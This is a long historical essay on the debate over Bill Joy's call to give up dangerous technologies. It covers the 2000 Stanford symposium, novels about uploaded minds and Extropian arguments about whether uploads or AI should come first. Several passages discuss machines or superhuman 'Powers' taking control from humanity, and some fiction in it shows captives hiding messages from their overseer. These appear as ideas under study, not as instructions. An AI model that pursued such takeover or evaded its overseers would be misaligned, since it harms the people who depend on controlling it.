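Joy traced his unease to a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where he was sitting with John Searle after a conference session. Kurzweil came over, and he and Searle resumed an argument from the stage. Kurzweil said people were going to become robots or fuse with them, and Searle said this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of such talk as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil as an inventor. When he read part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before publication, he felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

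The passage in the book that troubled him most describes a world in which machines do every job better than people. People might let the machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until nobody understood the system well enough to take back control and switching it off would be suicide. Or a small elite might keep control and have no use for everyone else. A ruthless elite could kill the rest of humanity, and a kind one could keep them healthy, occupied and engineered to be content, like domestic animals. Joy learned only on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. He found more support for it in Moravec's *Robot*, which compared people competing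 with robots in a free market to the South American marsupials that northern mammals had wiped out.

Joy also saw a danger in the ability of robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology to copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a single self-replicating machine or microbe can become many. Building a nuclear weapon had required, at least for a time, rare materials and secret information. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, so an individual or a small group could cause destruction on a scale once possible only for states.

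Joy considered two other ways to avoid the danger. People could leave for space, but most would have to stay behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Engineers could build defences, such as the artificial immune system that Drexler had proposed for the whole biosphere, but Joy feared that such a system might attack what it was supposed to protect. He concluded that the only remaining option was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous and the pursuit of some of the knowledge behind them.

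Joy's model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. International treaties on biological and chemical weapons later built on that decision. Inspectors would have to check companies as well as governments, on a scale nobody had attempted, and Joy admitted that people would lose some privacy and freedom. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

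The biological weapons precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Giving up a weapon also doesn't deprive the public of anything it wants to buy, whereas Joy noted that companies were developing the new technologies because they expected to sell them.

### "Our humanity may well be lost"

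Joy described two dreams of robotics. In the first, intelligent machines do our work and we live in leisure. In the second, we gradually replace ourselves with our technology and become nearly immortal by "downloading our consciousnesses". His warnings about robots mostly concern the first dream, in which machines compete with people who have stayed human.

Joy discussed the second dream in a few sentences, asking what the chances were that downloaded people would still be themselves, or even human. He thought it far more likely that a robotic existence would not resemble a human one in any sense we understand. He wrote that the robots would in no sense be our children, and that on this path "our humanity may well be lost".

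Joy offered no reasons for this, and he treated as one two questions that need different answers. To show that downloaded people would not be themselves, he would have to reject Moravec's pattern identity. He would need something close to body identity, which rules out survival in a machine however slow the change. Arguing that survival requires an unbroken process would not be enough, because the second dream, as Joy described it, is gradual.

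Joy could accept that people would survive uploading and still argue that they would no longer be human, because being human depends on having a mortal body or living a certain kind of life. N. Katherine Hayles had defended a similar view the year before Joy's essay. Even Moravec, who welcomed this future, expected people to survive their conversion into machines but become "ex-humans".

Joy could have built a better case from material he already had. He had spent his career trying to make software reliable, and he wrote that engineers tend to overestimate their ability to design things. He applied this lesson to robots, but it applies just as well to a program that is supposed to be somebody's mind. His argument about self-replication also covers uploads, since an upload can copy itself as easily as any other program. He could have used that argument to call uploading dangerous without taking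 a position on identity, because a copied person may be a threat even if every copy is still that person.

Joy's case for relinquishment does not depend on the loss of humanity, because engineered plagues would be just as deadly if uploading worked perfectly. The loss matters when he weighs what people would give up by relinquishing the technology. The greatest benefit was near immortality, and Joy wanted to show that it was worth less than it seemed. He borrowed the French writer Jacques Attali's idea that people have dreamed of four utopias: eternity, liberty, equality and fraternity. Joy preferred fraternity, in which each person's happiness depends on the happiness of others. That may be a good reason to want more than a long life, but someone could want fraternity and a long life.

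Joy flew to Los Angeles to discuss his worries with Danny Hillis, a co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Over dinner, Hillis answered briefly that the merger of people and robots Kurzweil described would come gradually, and that people would get used to it. Joy was not entirely surprised, because Kurzweil's book quoted Hillis as saying that he was as fond of his body as anyone, but would take a silicon one if it let him live to 200. Joy wrote that Hillis, unlike him, was at peace with the risks.

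Hillis was probably right about how people would react. But people can get used to losses as well as gains, and Kaczynski's warning was about just this kind of gradual change, in which people hand over control in small steps that each make sense. Elsewhere in the essay, Joy made the same point about technology in general, but he did not use it to answer Hillis.

### The Stanford symposium

On 1 April 2000 Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, brought the two sides together at Stanford for a free public symposium. *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?*, the announcement that Zero Powers (2000) forwarded to the Extropians list, named the main speakers as Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* also lists Merkle, the astronomer Frank Drake, Kevin Kelly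 of *Wired*, and John Koza, who invented genetic programming. An unsigned eyewitness report in The Integrity Papers, with the same title as the symposium, put the audience at 700 to 800.

Mike Linksvayer, a subscriber to the Extropians list who attended, heard two debates. The first was about how soon machines would match human intelligence. Kurzweil and Moravec expected rapid progress, while Holland and Koza expected slow progress. Holland compared AI with fusion power, where billions of dollars over five decades had not made up for the lack of a good enough theory. The second was about relinquishment. Joy argued for it with some support from Koza, and Merkle and Moravec argued against it with some support from Kurzweil. Hofstadter had not invited anyone who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain, so nobody argued Searle's case.

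Joy spoke mainly about disease. As Linksvayer remembered it, he feared that a few of the world's many disturbed people would engineer deadly pathogens in their basements, and he put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 per cent. He said little about how relinquishment would work. Merkle's answer on nanotechnology was a "broadcast architecture", in which tiny machines depend on instructions sent from outside, so they cannot get out of control on their own. Linksvayer was unconvinced, because anyone who found a security flaw could broadcast bad instructions.

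Linksvayer thought Merkle was right about technology but complained that he made wisecracks instead of trying to address Joy's points. The Integrity Papers, whose writer admired Joy, reported that Merkle avoided a direct question about whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive. Since these two witnesses had opposite sympathies, Merkle probably did leave Joy's main worry unanswered. The audience does not seem to have minded. Another subscriber, Jeff Davis, wrote that people forgot Joy's gloomy message as soon as he finished speaking and wanted to hear more about wonderful technology. Kurzweil made them laugh with a fake press release in which Joy gave up all work on computers. Half an hour later, according to The Integrity Papers, Kurzweil conceded that developing absolutely everything without restraint would be naive.

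Moravec replied in his talk that societies develop defences against new threats, much as living things developed immune systems. He said an engineered disease might do considerable damage if somebody released it, but a thousand times as many people would then work on stopping it as had worked on making it. He pointed to dynamite, which the world has learned to live with even though it in a sense reproduces itself, because people pass on the knowledge of how to make it. Unlike dynamite, however, a contagious disease can keep spreading after one person releases it, without anyone carrying out another attack.

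Joy's strongest point was that these technologies need no special materials and people can develop them on a small scale. Moravec replied that, if so, the possibility of stopping them is "essentially zero". Like Kurzweil, he expected competition to keep companies developing them, and he recalled the slogan "automate, emigrate, or evaporate" from the 1980s, when American manufacturers were losing to Japanese ones.

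He then mentioned full downloads as one possible way to evade biological threats, since downloaded people would no longer be biological. This is an argument that uploads would be safer than biological people, and it has no bearing on whether they would be safer than engineered AI. Uploading would also probably come too late, because Joy feared that one person might soon be able to make a plague, and uploading required far more advanced technology. Anyone who did escape this way would face the software viruses that Kurzweil had described. Moravec did not develop the idea, and went on to talk about robot vacuum cleaners and their descendants.

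Uploading came up again in the discussion. Linksvayer reported that several speakers described consciousness as a pattern that could presumably run on any material. Joy could have explained then why he thought humanity would be lost. Linksvayer saw no sign that he believed intelligence needs biology, and remembered him speaking approvingly of the biologist E. O. Wilson's hope of explaining all beliefs, even religious ones, in physical terms. So Joy's objection did not depend on belief in a soul. The Integrity Papers reports that he told the room, very quietly at the end, that they did not realise where the qualities they were discussing came from. He may have meant that feelings and motives grow out of a living body and its history, which would be a real reason for his fear, but neither witness reports that he explained the remark.

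### Was the danger as close as Joy thought?

Several critics thought Joy had believed the forecasts too readily. In the month of the symposium, Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accused him of tunnel vision. John Seely Brown was chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. They wrote that futurists like to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if the first step on a path made all the others trivial. They said Joy had jumped from self-copying peptides in a test tube to a species of robots, and from computer simulations of nanotechnology to nanotechnology out of control.

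A year later, Brown and Duguid (2001) returned to the subject at greater length in *Don't Count Society Out*, pointing out that nothing replicates by itself. An organism needs a suitable environment, and an artificial replicator would at first need a carefully controlled one, which people could take away. A germ that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys the conditions for its own survival. This argument is stronger for robots and nanotechnology than for disease, because the human body already provides the environment a pathogen needs, and a pathogen can kill a great many people before it runs out of hosts.

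Brown and Duguid's arguments about intelligence were weaker. In 2000 they wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way and would lack common sense for a long time to come. They added that artificial life would be no threat to society until it could do things like survive a committee meeting or join a union. In 2001 they cited a poll at an MIT robotics conference, where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. Given what AI could do by 2026, these arguments justified putting off worry for about 25 years at most.

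In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000) replied to Joy's essay almost line by line. Tihamer Toth-Fejel was an engineer who had written his master's thesis on self-replicating machines, and reading Drexler had once left him depressed for months about runaway nanotechnology. He had since come to think that self-replication was much harder than it looked. John von Neumann had described its logic half a century earlier, but nobody had yet built a general self-replicating machine. Designers could also keep a replicator's instructions outside it, as in Merkle's scheme, so Toth-Fejel worried less about accidents than about malice. He agreed with Joy that engineered microbes were a serious problem.

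The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos was more dismissive. In an extract in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he objected that faster chips will not necessarily be smarter, let alone able to replicate themselves. Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, called this scepticism shortsighted. He too rejected relinquishment, but he shared Joy's concern about self-replicating technologies. His views about what was technically possible were closer to Joy's than to those of most of Joy's critics.

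### Could anyone have stopped it?

In his main reply, *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil argued that the developments Joy feared were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Max More also thought they were inevitable. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he wrote that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered both huge benefits and military power. Governments had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though they are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect, so he saw no prospect of controlling every company and hidden group that might work on the new technologies.

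Brown and Duguid answered Joy with examples of technologies that society had slowed. In the 1950s people expected a small nuclear power plant in every home, and as late as 1974 experts predicted about 4,000 nuclear plants in the United States by the end of the century. The actual number was around 100, because protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties had greatly slowed the technology. Genetically modified food had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but boycotts and protests soon put its makers on the defensive, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

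Brown and Duguid meant these examples to reassure Joy, but the examples also support his case. If the public can slow a profitable technology without a world government, then Moravec's estimate of "essentially zero" is too low, at least for anything that depends on big companies and willing customers. The examples are weaker evidence that anyone could stop a secret laboratory, because a power station is hard to hide and a new food needs willing buyers, while someone making a weapon does not need the public's approval.

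### Would giving it up have been right?

More argued that relinquishment would fail, and that it would be wrong even if it worked, because billions of people were suffering from diseases that the new technologies might cure. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction of humanity" that people ignore because it happens to one person at a time. He also thought a partial ban would be worse than none, since responsible people would obey it and leave the power to people full of hatred. He accepted that developers might voluntarily avoid particular dangerous designs when safer ones were available, an approach he credited to Kurzweil.

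More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which belief in God is the best bet because it requires little and may prevent an infinite loss. He argued that Joy had made relinquishment look attractive by exaggerating its chance of success and leaving out most of what people would have to give up. But More also wrote that he would reject relinquishment even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he found survival inadequate without the freedom to seek knowledge and progress. This position removed a shared standard by which he and Joy could have compared risks. It would also have exposed many people to danger for the sake of a posthuman future they could never be part of.

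More granted that a runaway artificial superintelligence was a real danger and said that transhumanists had to keep working on it. His alternative was for people to absorb advances in computing as quickly and continuously as possible, both through the economy and by connecting computers directly to their bodies. The faster they did so, he wrote, the smaller the risk of the technology running away from them, because there would be no "us-versus-them situation". More did claim here that a route to greater intelligence that builds on humans is safer, but he was writing about enhancement in general, not uploading. He also gave no reason to expect enhanced people to keep up with machines that were not slowed by a human brain. He did not trust the motives that people would bring with them, and still wanted people to edit those motives or, as he now put it, to "debug human nature".

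Toth-Fejel argued against relinquishment in personal terms, asking readers what they would give for one more beautiful morning or one more night with someone they loved, and whether they would give that up to make a technological nightmare slightly less likely. Dertouzos objected that nobody can say even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, so nobody could judge in advance which technologies to give up. By the same reasoning, nobody has grounds for assuming that a technology will turn out well.

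### Who answered the charge about humanity?

Joy's remark about losing our humanity got the least attention. More, whose dissertation was about surviving change, called it "frustratingly offhand" and said he would address it separately. He also complained that Joy never discussed Kurzweil's scenario of a gradual merger, although Joy had described it in the paragraph before that remark. Brown and Duguid did not mention downloading in their reply of April 2000, and did not need to, since they thought even a good conversational robot was a long way off. Kurzweil had given his answer in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where he treated the merged civilisation as human, but this settles the matter only for readers who accept his use of the word.

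Toth-Fejel did answer Joy's claim that a robotic existence would be nothing like a human one. He asked whether people are human because of carbon and DNA, or because they love one another, recognise the truth and delight in the elegance of mathematics. People would be building robots in their own image, he wrote, so a robotic person could be human too. This argument applies to engineered robots as much as to uploads, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. It is also hard to reconcile with his complaint that Joy, like Kaczynski, had measured people by what they do rather than what they are, because loving and recognising the truth are things that people do.

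Although he was the one critic who argued directly that machines could be human, he was much less confident that the robotic person would be you. He asked what happens to the old brain when somebody copies it into silicon. He thought uploading was "a metaphysical problem", not an engineering or scientific one, and that time and money would not solve it. He hoped to live for thousands of years in a body of diamond-like material and titanium, but he was not much interested in a brain transplant and planned only to "add peripherals".

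Gelernter, whom Kaczynski had nearly killed, supplied the sort of premise missing from Joy's argument. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reports his view that the mind is not related to the brain as software is to a computer, because software can be moved to another computer but one person's mind cannot run on another person's brain. He is right about brains, since the second brain lacks the wiring that makes up the first person's mind. But Hanson and Merkle proposed to copy the wiring too. Gelernter's example therefore does not rule out uploading, though he may still be right that a computer would also need emotions, dreams and a sense of touch before it could think.

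Kevin Kelly answered Hofstadter's question with a flat no, and later published his reasons on his blog, The Technium, again under the symposium's title. He argued that replacement is rare in nature, because most new species find a place among the old ones, and that the minds people build will be more like aliens than like artificial humans. He saw no reason to clone human intelligence when the traditional kind is so easy to make. He expected people in 2100 to be amazed that anyone in 2000 thought they knew what a human was. He wrote that we are "far more likely to redefine ourselves than to disappear". Joy might have replied that if humanity keeps redefining itself, it could lose everything he cared about without anyone having to admit it.

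## What did novelists show going wrong with uploaded minds?

Bill Joy asked whether people would still be human after uploading. Novelists of the period mostly assumed that an upload could think and feel, and asked what would happen to it next. Forecasters had written a little about harm caused by uploads, as when Moravec proposed sending ex-humans into space for everyone's safety, but much less about harm done to uploads, the subject of most of these stories.

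### Captivity and forced labour

In *The Silicon Man* (1991), the novel Hanson had recommended to his readers, Platt described a man whose mind is put into a computer against his will. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Silicon Man & Protektor*, the story is set in 2030, when FBI agent James Bayley investigates LifeScan, a government-funded project to create AI for the military. He finds that its scientists have gone rogue and will kill to protect a more ambitious scheme. In the novel, LifeScan makes its AI by scanning a brain neuron by neuron instead of writing a program. The scientists scan Bayley's brain this way and stage a car crash to explain his death.

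The crime works because a destructive scan leaves a body, and with a plausible accident to explain it, the police have no reason to look for a prisoner. Bayley can't walk out or call for help, because everything he sees and does passes through a machine that his captors control. In *Escape Velocity*, Dery described the appeal of flying through cyberspace as one of Platt's "infomorphs", but Bayley did not choose to become one.

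In a review of *The Silicon Man* for a libertarian newsletter, Burns (1991) admired the novel but doubted its ending, which depends on "absolute power failing to corrupt". Readers of Vinge's *True Names* must place similar trust in its heroine.

Vinge's later story "The Cookie Monster" (2003) is about uploads held captive for profit. On her first day answering customers' questions for a giant software company, Dixie Mae Leigh gets an insulting e-mail that mentions a secret from her childhood, and she goes looking for the sender. In a nearby building she finds graduate students marking exams, who think it is a different date. One of them, Ellen Garcia, joins her. In another building they find students and intelligence analysts who have spent a month studying a single hour of internet traffic, and one of them is a second copy of Ellen. They work out that they are all uploads. A professor, Gerry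 Reich, recorded their minds when they came to take a test for a job.

Reich exploits the fact that a saved program can start again from the same point. New employees do their best work on their first day, so he gives the customer-support staff six days of training and one day of work, then restarts them with no memory of it. The exam markers get a single day. The surveillance team gets three months, then begins again with another hour of traffic. Hardly anyone runs long enough to lose interest or notice that the dates don't match. Reich's most valuable captive is Rob Lusk, a graduate student who believes he has one year left to finish his doctorate. Lusk is on his 1,237th run of that year, and his discoveries have given Reich the computers that hold everyone else.

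Hanson's uploads at least had to agree to be copied, but Reich copies people without asking or paying them. He also doesn't need the unusually hardy people whom Hanson expected lenders to look for, because almost anyone can stay enthusiastic for a day.

Vinge did give Reich some difficulties. Reich can't read his captives' thoughts directly, so he has to watch what they write and produce, or send in a spy. The spy believes that Reich will merge him back into his own body, which Ellen says is impossible. Reich also has to pass data from one run to the next so that Lusk's research can build on earlier results, and Lusk and a colleague hide messages to themselves in that data. By the end, Dixie Mae looks forward to the day they will come for Reich.

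Richard Morgan's novel *Altered Carbon* (2002) also shows uploaded minds being tortured. Most of its characters carry a small device near the top of the spine that records their minds, so that someone who dies can wake up in another body. Interrogators need only this existing life-saving equipment to load a captive's mind into a virtual world, where the captive can die under torture and start again. The simulation runs faster than real time, so a captive can suffer for days while little time passes outside. Hanson had mentioned this possibility in passing.

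### Waking up as the copy

In Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), a man traps an uploaded copy of himself. In 2045 Paul Durham wakes in a comfortable room and remembers that he is a Copy, Egan's word for an upload, and that he volunteered. The scan left the original Durham unharmed. The Copy runs seventeen times slower than a brain, so people outside would be a blur to him, and he wants to stop at once. Technical standards require every Copy to be able to shut itself down, or "bale out", and Durham's four earlier Copies all did so within fifteen minutes. When the fifth pulls the lever to bale out, it comes off in his hand. He finds a note from the original, who has disabled the shutdown mechanism and trusts him to accept the situation "with dignity and equanimity".

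In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), 98 per cent of Copies, as uploaded minds are called, come from people who were very old or terminally ill. Fifteen per cent of these Copies decide, usually within hours, that they can't bear to go on. Every Copy of a young and healthy person has chosen to end its own existence.

In Egan's explanation, a dying person has no other future to envy, but Durham was healthy. While preparing for the scan, he took comfort in thinking about the man who would walk out of the clinic, so he never fully accepted what would happen to the copy. Moravec had argued that when copying leaves two people, both are the original. Egan accepts this in the scene but shows that it offers little comfort, because if both men are Durham, then Durham really is the copy in the room.

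The scene also raises a problem about consent. The original would never have done this to a stranger, but he treats overruling his Copy as a kind of self-discipline. He has already rerun the earlier Copies hundreds of times, changing their surroundings in the hope that one would choose to stay. Hanson's uploaded lawyer also decides for someone who does not exist yet, and Hanson judged whether a copy's life was worth living by what she would accept before the copy was made.

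### Paying to exist

Copies who want to live also have to pay for computing. Egan imagined that by 2050 most of them would buy it on a world market, in units of a quadrillion instructions per second. Hanson estimated that a mind running at ordinary speed would need one such unit. A rich Copy such as the banker Thomas Riemann runs on hardware that his own foundation owns. Poorer Copies live in what one of them calls "the slums". They share processors with other users, and software moves them from continent to continent to wherever computing is cheapest.

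One of these poorer Copies, Peer, runs at a thirtieth of human speed at best. When a project to steer typhoons buys all the computing power on the market, he stops running for more than ten hours. He doesn't notice the gap until his friend Kate calls him and he looks at a graph. Peer thinks such delays make no difference, and would accept one computation a year. Kate is frightened, because Copies become easier to get rid of as they become more marginal.

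A mind that isn't running feels no pain, so it is hard to say how this hurts Peer, but he falls further behind the world outside and can't object to anything that happens while he is stopped. Durham, who is now selling a refuge to rich Copies, tells Riemann that governments could use the same computers to save tens of thousands of people from storms. He therefore expects them eventually to outlaw Copies, seize their trusts and destroy the stored scans. Durham has a reason to exaggerate, but his prediction doesn't depend on anyone being cruel, only on voters preferring living people.

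Egan's Copies are poor because the price of computing has been rising for fifteen years. Kurzweil and Moravec expected it to keep falling. Hanson predicted low pay for uploads but thought they would support themselves by working. Kate runs sixty-seven times slower than a person, so she could earn very little that way.

### Is it the same person?

Egan's short story "Learning to Be Me" (1990) uses a machine much like Moravec's portable mimic, except that it sits inside the skull. In infancy, everyone receives a small computer called a jewel. The jewel gets the same nerve signals as the brain, and a device called the teacher compares the jewel's responses with the brain's and corrects any difference. After the two have agreed for many years, surgeons can hand control of the body to the jewel and remove the brain before it ages.

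One day the narrator finds that he no longer controls his body. His teacher has failed, and he realises that he is the jewel. He can only watch while the brain, which has noticed nothing, carries on living and goes ahead with the operation. The surgeons give the narrator control of the body and destroy the brain. The operation looks like a complete success to friends and family.

Moravec's patient relies on the same kind of comparison. In Egan's story the comparison works perfectly for years and the jewel is conscious, but the surgeons still throw away a second mind. This objection applies most strongly to methods that run a complete copy beside a complete brain. Gradual replacement mostly avoids it because two whole minds never run at once.

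In *Permutation City*, Francesca Deluca, who has terminal cancer, refuses the scan that her daughter Maria wants to buy for her. Francesca thinks Copies are intelligent, but she considers it a matter of semantics whether one would be "the same person". Her sense of who she is does not include a Copy, so having one would not make her feel better about dying. Maria answers that, by that reasoning, a twenty-year-old who can't picture being fifty might as well kill herself. But a woman of fifty has lived through the years in between, whereas Francesca would have to accept a future that begins after her death.

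Egan also pushed pattern identity to an extreme. Durham's computers work through ten seconds of his Copy's life as ten thousand moments in scrambled order, and the Copy counts to ten without noticing. Durham concludes that the moments of a mind can belong together even if they are scattered through space and time like dust, and on that basis he offers rich Copies immortality for two million ecus (European currency units) each. In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers, Egan noted that an essay by Moravec contains essentially the same idea. He said he did not take the theory very seriously because, if it were true, far more observers would find themselves surrounded by chaos than in a universe with uniform physical laws.

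### Minds that someone has edited

In Robert Sawyer's *The Terminal Experiment* (1995), an engineer named Peter Hobson makes three simulations of his own mind to investigate death. From one he removes everything connected with having a body, to imitate life after death. From another he removes the knowledge that it will age and die, to imitate immortality. He leaves the third unchanged for comparison. The simulations escape into the computer network, and one of them arranges the murder of a man who had an affair with Hobson's wife. Hobson has to find out which one did it.

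The editing played a part, but the motive came from Hobson. All three simulations remember the affair and start with the anger that he never acted on. They also have fewer reasons to hold back, since they have no body to imprison or career to lose. Vinge had worried that uploaded minds might inherit human motives in this way.

Peer, the poor Copy in *Permutation City*, edits himself. Before climbing down an endless skyscraper, he removes any need for food, sleep, sex or company, and any wish for a change of scenery. He adds false memories so that seven minutes of climbing seem to have gone on forever. It is the purest joy he can imagine. When Kate asks him to make a second version of himself and hide with her in a secret city, he can't concentrate, so he selects "clarity" from a menu of mental states and then agrees.

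Max More trusted people's own values to guide the changes they made to themselves. Peer, an uploaded man in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, chooses all of his changes and harms nobody. But he can also adjust the state of mind in which he chooses, and in a different state he might have refused. People's values are a weaker guide when they can edit the mind that does the choosing.

### Hostile successors

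Other novelists imagined uploads as a threat to everyone else. In Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998), uploads altered themselves to think far faster than any human, and their descendants live on Jupiter. Viruses broadcast from the planet have made electronic computers unusable, so people calculate with mechanical and chemical machines. An elite human force, the Division, keeps watch and prepares to bombard Jupiter with comets.

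The Division has good reason to fear its uploaded neighbours, who have already done serious damage and whose speed and self-improvement have made them impossible to predict. But the narrator, Ellen May Ngwethu, also believes that no program can be conscious, so she doesn't think destroying them would be murder. If she is wrong, she is planning a massacre. MacLeod made the harm uploads cause and the harm they might suffer part of the same decision, and Ellen's belief about consciousness makes it easier for her to kill them.

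The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) credits MacLeod's novel with the phrase "the rapture of the nerds", a joke about the Singularity. The phrase also appears in Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), a novel made of nine stories that *Asimov's* magazine printed between June 2001 and December 2004. A character named Pamela uses it to dismiss her former husband's decision to upload.

The uploads in the first of Stross's stories need protection. HILOBROW's *Hadron Age SF (42)* explains that they are the scanned brains of California spiny lobsters and want to escape human interference. The hero finds them work in space and helps set a legal precedent for the rights of uploaded minds. Later stories follow his family for decades, as uploads and automated companies develop into minds that humans can no longer understand. By the seventh story, a gigantic computer is consuming the old nations' land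 and will eventually use up the whole solar system's mass. Little room is left near the Sun for people with bodies, and characters who still want bodies meet in a habitat floating in Saturn's atmosphere.

These successors push people out because they want more computing power, and building computers requires the matter people live on. Stross's world also has a strong taboo against reading another person's mind, which developed after spy agencies began searching people's memories. The taboo protects people from one another but doesn't stop the successors from building more computers.

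### A kinder future

Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) gives a largely favourable picture of uploaded life. By the late thirtieth century, most people descended from humans live as software in communities called polises. They have plenty of computing power and choose their own appearance and surroundings, and nobody may alter a citizen's mind without permission. A polis grew the mind of the main character, Yatima, from a kind of digital seed rather than copying it from a human, and Yatima lives as an equal among the descendants of uploads.

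In *Diaspora*, two neutron stars collide, and the radiation will ruin life on Earth. Citizens of the polises borrow robot bodies to warn people who still have biological bodies and offer to upload them, but many suspect a trick. The book reads almost like an illustration of Moravec's warning about a species that chooses to stay weak.

Egan's citizens are safer than the people in *Permutation City* because no computer owner can switch them off and no outsider can access their minds. They are not obviously kinder. If the two books are a fair comparison, an upload's welfare depends more on who controls the computer than on the quality of the scan.

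### What a story can show

Enthusiasts had listed nearly all the features that cause harm in these stories as benefits. Moravec, for example, had welcomed backups, adjustable speed and minds that could edit themselves. The novelists add a second person who controls these features.

It also connects the two kinds of harm, since the two Ellens agree that anyone Reich had enslaved for a century might send him a deadly disease instead of the cancer cure he wanted. Egan came to a similar view about his own novel *Permutation City*, in which intelligent creatures evolve inside a simulation. He later regretted having treated this uncritically, because billions of sentient beings would have to suffer and die in the process. He thought that an AI bred like this "would have every right to despise its creators".

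Egan was writing about engineered minds, but an upload would be at least as likely to resent such treatment, because it started as a person with a life outside. This is a problem for anyone who wants uploads for the sake of safety, since the obvious ways to control a dangerous upload are to confine it, edit it or restart it from an earlier copy, all of which are portrayed as crimes in the stories.

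None of this shows that such crimes are likely. A plot needs something to go wrong, so the number of unhappy uploads in fiction doesn't indicate how many there would be in life. Novelists also invent figures, as Egan did with his suicide rates, and describe technology that may not be possible. Egan admits that computing a Copy's later moments before its earlier ones would almost certainly be impossible, and says he included the scenes because they seemed the simplest way to dramatise an idea. Readers can still test the mechanism. If a mind is a program that somebody can save and restart, Reich's scheme would work, whether or not anyone would try it.

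Some of the writers have said much the same about their work. In *Dude you broke the future*, Stross (2018) told an audience that his job was "to tell lies for money". In a 2023 remark quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, he said that science-fiction authors are "not futurists, we're entertainers". Cory Doctorow, who has written Singularity stories with Stross, compared science-fiction authors' relation to futurism with romance novels' relation to love in an article on the Lifeboat Foundation's site.

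Readers have used Stross's *Accelerando* as a forecast. Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity* quotes a 2011 essay in which he complained that people who had read the book assumed he was an "extropian zealot" who believed in uploading. In that essay, reprinted in CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity*, he wrote that uploading is "not obviously impossible", but that people would have long theological arguments about it if it ever became plausible. A forum post titled *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* calls the book's broad outline a fairly reasonable picture of how advanced AI might arrive. In May 2026, posting as cstross, Stross warned readers never to believe the book is optimistic about technology, because by the end the human species is extinct and survives only as simulations or memories in "something arguably not alive".

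## Why did some Extropians want to upload before anyone built AI?

In 1999 a subscriber to the Extropians list who signed himself den Otter wanted to upload before anyone built an AI, because he feared that the first superhuman mind would have everyone in its power. He wanted to be one of the superhuman minds himself, and did not think that minds of human origin would be kinder than an AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hoped to write an AI that could improve itself, thought that waiting for uploads would probably get everyone killed. The two men argued about it in March 1999, in July and August, and at the end of the year. They compared uploads with engineered AI more directly than Moravec, Vinge or Hanson had, and they put numbers on the comparison.

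### Who goes first?

Subscribers used the word "Power", from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, for a mind far beyond human intelligence. In March Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30 per cent chance of survival. He thought the most realistic dates were 2020 for a self-improving AI and 2040 for the first human to become a Power, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. With so little time, he was willing to accept whichever kind of Power came first, AI or human.

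On 25 March den Otter replied that he would accept only a Singularity in which he personally became a Power. Any other Power would be unpredictable, and he would be completely at its mercy, whether it had started as a person or a program. He argued that a rational person would therefore accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until he could take part. If war threatened, he thought people should escape to Mars and continue uploading research there.

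Michael Lorrey, another subscriber, pointed out that somebody has to be first, because if everyone blocks everyone else, nobody uploads. He wanted to screen candidates for character, using interviews with lie detectors and voice-stress analysers to find out how they felt about integrity and keeping their word. They would also take something like an oath of office, since he thought being a god would be an office.

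Less than two hours later, den Otter explained why he thought screening would fail. It would catch bad liars and openly unstable people but miss the really dangerous ones, who could train themselves to beat the tests or bribe the testers. The rich and powerful had no reason to submit to it, and nobody could be sure of having tested everyone. Even an honest, benevolent candidate might turn into a genocidal Power afterwards, because nobody could predict how a superhuman mind's ethics would change. Better tests might catch the liars, but no test of a human being can rule out that later change. The same uncertainty gave den Otter a reason to distrust his own future self, though he never drew that conclusion.

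He proposed that a group pool its money and brainpower and upload at the same moment. Nobody would have to trust anyone, because everyone would start equal. He had no idea what would happen next, but said it would no longer be a human problem.

The timing mattered because an upload could use its extra speed to improve itself. A mind running a million times faster than a brain would do almost two years of thinking in a one-minute head start. The members of the group would have to start within a tiny fraction of a second of each other, and then keep improving at the same pace.

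Yudkowsky answered that if AI Powers were hostile, human ones would almost certainly be hostile too. Only the first human to become a Power would then survive, so everyone would sabotage everyone else's project. He put den Otter's initial chance of winning at one in six billion and said it could never exceed one in a hundred. He thought an upload that kept its human self wouldn't kill its fellow humans, so in that case it hardly mattered who uploaded first.

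In another message that day, Yudkowsky said that if anyone could upload people, it would be a huge organisation, and it would choose a known altruist such as Lee Daniel Crocker, a fellow subscriber. Crocker replied that in the organisation's place he wouldn't trust himself.

### Yudkowsky's case against waiting

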